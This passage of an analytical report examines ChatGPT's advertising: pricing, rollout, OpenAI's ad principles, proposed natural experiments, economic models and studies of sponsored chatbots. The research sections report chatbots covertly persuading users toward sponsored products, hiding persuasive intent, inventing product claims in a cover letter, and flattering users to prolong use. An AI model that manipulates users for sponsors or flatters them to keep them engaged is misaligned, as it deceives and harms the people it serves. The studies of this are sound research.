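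ChatGPT has sometimes matched ads to conversations in unsubtle ways. Buchodi's *How ChatGPT serves ads*, based on traffic captured from consenting users' phones, found that one account received six different ads in conversations on six topics. A conversation about seeing the Great Wall and the Forbidden City produced an ad for Chinese food delivery.

### What the ads reward

The launch price of $60 per thousand views is 6 cents per view. If a message costs 1 cent to answer, OpenAI would have to show an ad with at least one message in six to cover the cost of a longer conversation.

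Most campaigns now pay for clicks or results instead. OpenAI recommends that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. At $4 a click, an ad earns OpenAI as much as it did at launch only if 1.5% of the people who see it click. New Street has warned that its own estimate of about $5 a click may be too high, according to Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026).

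When advertisers pay per click, ad revenue depends more on a conversation's subject than on its length. A short exchange about which mattress to buy can earn more than a hundred messages about a lonely weekend. EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* reports OpenAI's claim that 20% of weekly users show "commercial intent". OpenAI does not show ads in conversations about a user's own mental health, so some of the conversations most likely to involve emotional dependence cost money to answer but earn nothing from ads.

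Dependence could still raise ad revenue indirectly. Someone who confides in ChatGPT every night is more likely to also ask it which mattress to buy, and with personalisation on, OpenAI can use what it learns in one conversation to choose an ad in another. As with subscriptions, the company has a stronger incentive to bring people back than to prolong each conversation.

### Who sees ads and what it costs to avoid them

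ChatGPT shows ads to adults on the Free and Go tiers. By May, American advertisers could also reach people who were not logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. OpenAI excludes accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, partly by predicting age from how people use the service. Temporary Chats, which don't use or add to ChatGPT's memory, have no ads either. In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI began without personalised ads.

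Many people on these tiers don't see ads. Similarweb and Graphite estimate that 45.7% of eligible users see them in the United Kingdom, 43.4% in the United States and 27.8% in Mexico, according to Digiday.

Anyone who wants no ads can pay for Plus or Pro. People on the Free tier can also choose an ad-free version with fewer messages and without some tools, such as image generation and deep research. When they reach the message limit, a banner may offer to let them continue if they upgrade or turn ads back on, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Go subscribers can't choose the limited ad-free version, even though they already pay for ChatGPT.

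The ads have become more prominent and their labels less prominent. The first ads appeared in a shaded box with the word "sponsored" at the top. AdExchanger found that by October the box was gone and the label was off to one side. OpenAI replied that people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad.

Digiday's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT ads a visual upgrade* describes a test in which OpenAI tried larger pictures, buttons such as "shop now" and a shopping format that could place three or four ads side by side. On 5 October, OpenAI introduced larger visual ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). Because the user is already waiting, these ads add advertising space without adding messages.

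In September, OpenAI launched Sponsored Agents, chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an ad. AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* reports that the brand decides what information the agent relies on. Businesses outside the United States later gained access to such agents, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More*. Because these conversations are themselves ads, OpenAI may eventually have a reason to make them longer, even if it doesn't do the same to ordinary conversations.

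### OpenAI's principles and what outsiders can check

In January, OpenAI published five principles for its ads. Outsiders can check parts of each principle, but not the parts most relevant to sycophancy and engagement.

| Principle | What outsiders can check | What only OpenAI can see |
|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment: ads widen access to AI | Free limits, features and prices | Whether ad revenue pays for them |
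| Answer independence: ads don't influence answers | Labels, placement, and answers to the same question with and without ads | Whether ad revenue affects training |
| Conversation privacy: chats stay private from advertisers | Published terms and the data sent when someone clicks | How the company uses chats internally |
| Choice and control: users can limit or avoid ads | Whether the settings work and what they cost | How many people use them |
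| Long-term value: no optimising for time spent | How often and how long volunteers use ChatGPT | Reward signals, A/B tests and launch decisions |

OpenAI says that it uses separate models and code to choose the ad and write the answer, and that the choice of ad doesn't affect the answer. Buchodi's captured traffic is consistent with this, since each ad arrived as its own block of data in the same stream as ChatGPT's reply. But advertising could still influence answers in other ways. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to ask more questions about budgets and brands, the conversations would give the ads system more information to use, even if no advertiser had influenced the replies. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, and the captured traffic couldn't show whether it has.

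OpenAI has also made some of its commitments more precise in ways that leave more room for ads. In January it said ads could not appear near topics such as "health, mental health or politics". Its help page now refers to "personal health", and its engineers told AdExchanger that an ad might be acceptable when someone is learning about mental illness in general. The distinction is sensible, but it relies on a model to distinguish a student's question about depression from a patient's.

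Similarly, OpenAI promised in February to build safeguards against narrow targeting. By August it was letting advertisers build custom audiences from lists of email addresses or phone numbers. This is compatible with the privacy principle as written, because it doesn't give advertisers anyone's conversations.

The fifth principle, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," is the most relevant to the business-model hypothesis. Awan likewise told AdExchanger that OpenAI isn't using ads to keep people on the platform longer. One piece of evidence for the claim is that in March, when ads were already running, the company said it was reducing the teaser phrases that encouraged people to keep reading.

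Outsiders can't test the claim by timing conversations, because conversations might grow longer as ChatGPT becomes more useful, or shorter as it answers faster, whatever OpenAI is optimising for. The evidence would be in how OpenAI chooses between versions, including the reward signals it uses and the results managers look at before a launch. OpenAI has disclosed parts of this process, most fully after the GPT-4o failure, but it has not shown how it chooses models now that it sells ads.

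The principle also doesn't mention return visits, so OpenAI could follow it while pursuing another daily-user target like the one from October 2025. More frequent visits give OpenAI more chances to show ads. OpenAI now tells advertisers how many times the average person saw their ads, but it offers this figure as a measure of a campaign, not as a target for ChatGPT.

### The arguments for and against

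OpenAI's main defence is that ads fund access for people who can't pay. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026), Friar said the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". About one in twelve weekly users pays, so without ads the free tier might be worse or might not exist. Benji Shomair, the vice-president in charge of monetisation, says OpenAI ranks user trust first, value to users second and value to advertisers last (AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*).

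In March the company reported that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them. In August it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong". The announcements don't define these measures or give figures. A low dismissal rate is weak evidence of approval, since most people scroll past an ad they don't like. Trust is also a poor test of sycophancy, because participants in the quarrel experiments trusted the flattering chatbot more.

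The ads in ChatGPT put some people off. After Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials mocked ads in chatbots, downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 a day in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, according to Appfigures data cited by AdExchanger. However, the commercials would have attracted attention whatever their message, and new Claude users may have kept using ChatGPT too.

Critics mostly worry about what OpenAI will do later. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* notes that Facebook settled with the FTC over its privacy promises in 2011, yet data on up to 87 million people later reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the American test began and explained why in a New York Times essay in February 2026. She did not object to ads in themselves and expected the first ones to follow the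 company's principles, but she feared that advertising would create strong incentives to override those principles later.

Hitzig's argument is hard to test in the first year, when OpenAI earns little from ads and has good reason to be careful. But the incentive she describes could grow much stronger. According to AdExchanger, OpenAI aims for $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030. If it also reached its earlier forecast of 2.6 billion weekly users, it would need to earn about $38 a year from each of them, compared with $1 at the rate announced in August. To earn that much, it would have to show more ads, charge more for them or persuade people to use ChatGPT more.

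Financial pressure can also override the principles of a company that doesn't sell ads. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) connects Altman's change of mind with internal projections of a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. Without ads, OpenAI would have had to make up that loss another way, perhaps by pushing free users harder to subscribe. The useful comparison is therefore between ChatGPT with ads and a ChatGPT under equal pressure to earn money by other means.

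### The rollout as a natural experiment

Ads reached countries at different times, so researchers could estimate their effect by difference-in-differences, a comparison between regions that would also suit a study of Meta's data policy. Suppose free users in one country send an average of 40 messages a week before ads begin and 46 afterwards, while free users in a country without ads go from 40 to 43 over the same period. The estimated effect of ads is the first country's increase minus the second's, or (46 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 3 messages a week.

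The estimate is right only if use would have grown equally in both countries without ads. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether use grew equally in the months before ads began. They should also account for eligible users who saw no ads. If 43.4% of eligible users saw ads and nobody else was affected, an average increase of 3 messages per eligible user would mean about 7 extra messages for each person who saw them.

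Outside researchers have already used a similar method to study another change to ChatGPT. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) examined OpenAI's decision to make web search available to everyone. It compared the browsing records of 945 households that had used ChatGPT without logging in with those of 429 households that used Gemini but not ChatGPT, and found no sign that the groups had been diverging before the change. ChatGPT use then rose, with no detectable overall fall in conventional searches. The same method could show whether people visit ChatGPT more often once it carries ads, but visit counts can't show whether the chatbot flatters them.

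As with Meta, the most serious flaw is that countries and tiers may share models. Suppose OpenAI began training ChatGPT to prolong conversations because it now sells ads, and this added 2 messages a week everywhere. The true effect of advertising would then be 5 messages a week, but the calculation would still give 3, because the country without ads would have gained the same 2. Difference-in-differences can measure how seeing ads affects people, but not how selling ads changes company decisions that affect every user, which is the main concern of the business-model hypothesis.

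Comparing free users with Plus subscribers in the same country has this problem and others. In August, as ads reached dozens more countries, OpenAI also removed the text limit on Free and Go and changed their default model. If free users then sent more messages, the cause might be the ads, the new model or the removal of the limit. A comparison between countries avoids this difficulty if the limit and the model changed everywhere at once, but not if those changes affected some countries more than others.

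People also choose their tier, so ads can change a tier's average use by changing who is in it. Suppose 10% of free users send 130 messages a week and the rest send 30, an average of 40. If half of the heavy users upgrade to avoid the ads, the average among the remaining free users falls to about 35, even though nobody sends fewer messages. Researchers can avoid this problem by grouping people by the tier they used before the ads began, but this requires records that follow individual accounts, which OpenAI holds.

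Outsiders can avoid the problem of choice by sending the same scripted messages from accounts in countries with and without ads, on free and paid tiers. If the free version with ads agreed more readily with mistakes or was slower to end the conversation after a goodbye, that would be evidence against OpenAI's claim that advertising does not affect answers. Equal results would be less informative, again because advertising might already have changed the model behind all the accounts.

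The rollout is also using up its own comparison group. With ads in 89 countries by October 2026, few large markets remained without them, so the best evidence comes from the months between February and August. To let others judge what happened then, OpenAI would have to publish:

- the date on which ads started in each country, and the share of eligible users who saw them each week;
- weekly messages, days of use and length of conversations before and after, with users grouped by their original tier;
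- the dates of changes to models, message limits and prices, and which tiers and countries each change affected;
- results from the same tests of sycophancy and emotional reliance for every model version, including those from before the ads;
- the definitions and results of its trust measures;
- the reward signals and A/B test results that decided each launch, and whether ad revenue, time spent or return visits counted among them.

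OpenAI could also withhold ads from a random group of free users for a year and publish how their use differed from that of other free users. Random assignment would keep differences between countries and people's choice of tier from skewing the comparison. But both groups would use the same models, so the experiment could not show whether selling ads had changed ChatGPT for everyone. Judging that would still require the company's records of how it trains and chooses its models.

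## Models and experiments on what ads do to chatbots

Advertising could bias a chatbot's answers towards sponsors, lead the company to prolong use, or deepen people's emotional attachment to it. Biased answers are a familiar risk of advertising in any medium. The business-model hypothesis is mainly about longer use and, for chatbots, attachment. OpenAI keeps its usage records private, but economists have modelled when a chatbot company gains from showing ads, and other researchers have put ads into chatbots to see how people respond.

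### When it pays to leave an ad out

Zhang and colleagues model a company that decides, each time a free user asks something, whether to include an ad in the answer. The ad earns money immediately if the user engages with the answer instead of going elsewhere. But each ad also makes the user more likely to leave for good. An answer without an ad earns nothing immediately but adds to the user's good experience of the service. As this experience accumulates, the user becomes more likely to stay, and subscribes once it passes a threshold.

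The company should show the ad if

P × R ≥ β × (F − A)

where P is the probability that the user engages with an answer that contains an ad, and R is what the ad earns if they do. F is the user's expected future value to the company after an ad-free answer, A is the same value after an answer with an ad, and β is a number below 1 that discounts future money. The cost of answering the current message drops out because the company pays it either way.

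Suppose an ad earns 6 cents when the user engages, and 80% of users do, so its expected revenue is 4.8 cents. If β is 0.95, the company should show it as long as it lowers the user's future value by no more than about 5 cents. For a casual user the loss might be 2 cents. For someone close to subscribing it might be 10 cents, and the company would do better to leave the ad out. If a subscriber is worth $340, as in the earlier example, a 10-cent loss means that the ad lowers the chance of subscribing by only one in 3,400. (These figures are invented.)

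Zhang and colleagues then simulated 500 users over 20 periods. Showing ads in every answer brought in more money at first but drove users away and slowed subscriptions. Switching to ad-free answers later did not fully repair the damage. They also tested different market conditions, running five simulations of 300 users for each set of conditions. The table shows the company's average total payoff in the model's own units. The last column gives the share of active non-subscribers who got ad-free answers under the best policy.

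| Market condition | Always ads | Never ads | Best policy | Ad-free share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users sensitive to ads | 1.40 | 8.42 | 9.19 | 92% |
| Users tolerant of ads | 1.41 | 2.27 | 3.65 | 87% |
| High ad revenue | 1.83 | 2.34 | 3.85 | 87% |
| Low ad revenue | 0.82 | 7.04 | 7.22 | 92% |
| High serving cost | 1.36 | 3.62 | 5.13 | 64% |
| Low serving cost | 1.36 | 7.30 | 8.16 | 93% |
| Strong competition | 1.34 | 4.16 | 5.20 | 84% |
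| Weak competition | 1.35 | 4.97 | 6.03 | 86% |

Never showing ads beat always showing them in all eight cases. But the researchers chose the parameters themselves, and one assumption counts heavily against ads. In the model, an answer shown with an ad adds nothing to the user's good experience, however helpful the answer is. A real user who gets a good answer above an ad for shoes may still think better of ChatGPT. Another assumption favours ads, because the simulation applies a serving cost only to ad-free answers.

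The model also implies that competition favours ad-free answers, because users who dislike an ad can more easily switch to a rival. The proof relies on an assumption about how competition changes the long-term advantage of ad-free answers, and the simulation doesn't clearly show the effect, since the ad-free share was slightly lower under strong competition. The proof compares users with the same history, while competition also changes which users remain. Even if competition reduces advertising, it may not reduce engagement-seeking. Banchio and colleagues found that social media platforms may respond to rivals by showing more harmful content, so a chatbot company could cut its ads while making its chatbot clingier.

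### When ads pay for better answers

In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) also let the company choose the quality of its answers. In their model, a company without rivals offers several plans that differ in quality, amount of advertising and price. Quality covers the choice of model, the effort it puts into an answer and the usage allowance, and higher quality costs more to supply. Ads make a plan less useful, because sponsors may influence recommendations and users may trust the answers less or hold back personal details. But better answers also make the ads more valuable, because a chatbot that identifies what someone needs can match ads to those needs more closely.

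Advertising can pay for a useful service for people who would get none if the company sold only subscriptions. However, mid-range plans, which carry some ads, get worse. The company can then charge more for its ad-free plan without improving it, because the alternatives are less attractive. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone values the ad-free plan at $30 a month and a mid-range plan at $15, but pays only $8 for the mid-range plan. That plan leaves her $7 better off, so she will pay at most $23 for the ad-free one. If ads lower the mid-range plan's value to $12, it leaves her only $4 better off, and she will pay up to $26 for the ad-free one. ChatGPT's ad-free Plus plan still cost $20 in October 2026, so this effect has not appeared there, perhaps because OpenAI has rivals.

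The two models lead to different views of regulation. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, a far-sighted company limits its ads in its own interest, because ads mean fewer subscribers later. In the model by Ji and colleagues, lower-quality plans with ads help sell expensive ones, so the company's interest can conflict with that of its users. In that case, a moderate legal limit on ads could leave users better off overall than either no limit or a complete ban, because a ban would remove the revenue that pays for better answers. Ji and colleagues also find that cheaper computing can lead a company to show fewer ads to some users while earning more from ads in total. Showing fewer ads would therefore not necessarily mean that the company depended less on advertising.

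Whether people really move between plans like this matters to both models. In the main version of Zhang and colleagues' model, subscribers never leave. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026), in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, studied people's preferences in four experiments with 1,063 participants. When they offered one plan with ads alongside a limited free plan and an ad-free subscription, free users tended to move up to the plan with ads, but subscribers tended to move down to it. When they offered two plans with ads, free users still moved up, and subscribers were more likely to stay. ChatGPT also has two tiers with ads, Free and Go, although neither includes everything in Plus.

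### A choice that both models leave out

In both models, the company can't decide how much its chatbot flatters people or tries to keep them talking. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* considers both the demand for sycophancy and its supply, but its comparison of existing chatbots doesn't model a company's decision either.

As a simple extension, suppose a more flattering version adds m messages a month, each of which earns a in ads and costs k to answer. Suppose it also raises the user's future value by G because they are more likely to come back. The company's gain is then m × (a − k) + G. Under a flat subscription a is zero, so each extra message loses money and flattery is profitable only if G exceeds m × k.

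In an invented example, flattery leads a user to send 20 extra messages, which cost 1 cent each to serve, and raises the chance that the user stays another month by 0.1 percentage points. A company whose subscribers are worth $340 each loses 20 cents on the messages but gains 34 cents from retention. A company that earns 2 cents a message from ads and values a user at $60 gains 20 cents on the messages, after serving costs, and 6 cents from retention. Both companies profit from the flattery, but if it lengthened conversations without bringing anyone back, only the company with ads would gain. The experiments on flattery have not measured the real values of m and G.

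### Ads inside the answers

ChatGPT displays its ads separately from its answers. Qiu and Mei (2026) note in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that the other major systems in use also keep a visible boundary between the two. Much of the experimental research concerns a more intrusive kind of ad, in which the chatbot promotes a product within its reply.

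Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot of this kind for *GenAI Advertising*, later published as *Ads that Talk Back*. The chatbot inferred each person's interests and personality from their messages, picked a product related to the topic and worked it into the answer. The researchers randomly assigned 179 people to a version with no ads, unlabelled ads, or ads with a small "Sponsored" link. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, making six groups of about 30 people. The researchers asked them to use the chatbot for about 11 minutes, mostly for writing and planning tasks.

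In the groups with ads, 67% to 88% of people noticed products or brands, but many did not realise these were advertising. One said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions", and others mistook the product links for references. About half of those who had the "Sponsored" link never noticed it. With GPT-4o, people rated the version with unlabelled ads as more helpful and credible than the version without ads. However, the groups had just 30 people each, so a comparison between two of them would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.7 standard deviations.

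If the preference is real, it creates a risk for any company that trains its model on users' ratings. Users could give a thumbs-up to product placement that they mistake for good advice, and the model would learn to do more of it. The answers with ads were not always better. In one teacher's cover letter, the chatbot claimed that she designed classroom materials on Canva, a graphics service, apparently to mention the product. Once people learned about the ads, many called them manipulative or intrusive.

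A much larger study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books it had favoured. The last column shows how accurately they identified the promoted books, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

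| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

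Persuasion made far more difference than placement. Listing sponsored books first in the chat raised their share by only 4.4 percentage points compared with the search page, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's ordinary ads are closer to this placement than to persuasion. Its Sponsored Agents, which let a brand's own chatbot talk to the user, could have effects more like those in the lower rows, although users know that an advertiser is behind them.

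The labels did not clearly help. They were associated with a fall of 5.7 points, which was also not statistically significant, although the study's margin of error includes a fall of up to about 12 points. One of the five models tested was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the results did not differ significantly between models. Anthropic's promise protects people who use its own ad-free chatbot, but a developer might therefore still be able to build a shopping assistant on Claude that favours sponsors.

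It is less clear how much this persuasion harmed anyone. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept their book when the researchers offered $1 instead, with no significant differences between groups. When participants learned which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were probably no worse than the others. Real advertisers may pay most to promote products that have high profit margins or sell poorly on their merits, so steering users towards those products could harm them more.

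*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) similarly points out that in several other tests of sponsor bias, the product a model picks doesn't show how much the user benefits. It also suggests that a shopping assistant could favour a sponsor through its choice of questions. For example, an assistant that asks about battery life but never about repairs may lead someone to a sponsor's phone without saying anything false. The paper's own test had no human participants, so it can't show how well this would work on people.

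Users can sometimes counteract the bias. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with 12 models. A user request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the models' preference for sponsored products in every case except when those products were harmful. Users also need a reason to make the request, and in the book study only 22% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot without labels noticed any bias.

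Clear labels could give them one, but might also make users trust the company less. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Qin and colleagues in which labelling an ad for a product that users were looking for made them see the AI as less neutral and trust it less. A company that wants to keep its users' trust may therefore prefer less noticeable labels, as well as less biased advice.

Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* warns that paid influence could extend from purchases to political beliefs. The ad experiments described here concern products, and people may be harder to persuade about politics than about which novel to read.

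### Longer use and attachment

None of these experiments measured emotional dependence or compared how long people used a chatbot with and without ads over days or weeks. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla found higher "engagement" with longer ads than with shorter ones. But they define engagement as a person's immediate response to a search task, which is weak evidence of whether someone will spend more time with a chatbot next month.

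Seeing ads may reduce use. People spent slightly longer on Facebook when researchers hid most of the ads, and Zhang and colleagues assume that ads drive chatbot users away too. Ads might also weaken attachment. People may confide less in a chatbot that carries ads, and someone who tells a chatbot less about their life has less reason to feel that it knows them. In a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, cited by Ji and colleagues, 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation once an assistant carried ads, though people don't always act on such statements.

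The business-model hypothesis is about how a company responds to having ads in its chatbot. It might make the chatbot warmer or more flattering to win back users who left because of the ads, and it would have more to gain from each extra message. An experiment that adds ads to an otherwise unchanged chatbot doesn't measure this response, and neither does a comparison of countries with and without ads in ChatGPT.

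Attachment could also make biased answers more harmful. Participants in the book study had only just met the chatbot, yet most went along when it openly tried to persuade them. Someone who has confided in a companion for months may be easier to persuade, or quicker to notice that it has started trying to sell them something. Nobody in these experiments had that kind of relationship with the chatbot.

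A trial like the month-long study of ChatGPT by OpenAI and MIT could measure the direct effects of ads. Researchers would randomly give half the participants a version with ads, then compare the two groups' voluntary use and emotional dependence.

Studying the company's response requires training different models. Williams and colleagues trained a model on the approval of simulated users. Researchers could adapt their method by rewarding one copy of a model for simulated ad revenue and another for simulated subscription renewals. If the copy trained on ad revenue became more sycophantic than the other, or did more to keep users from ending conversations, that would support the business-model hypothesis more directly than the existing experiments do. The strength of this evidence would still depend on whether the simulated users stayed, clicked and renewed for the same reasons as real ones.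 Researchers could check that only against data that chatbot companies hold.
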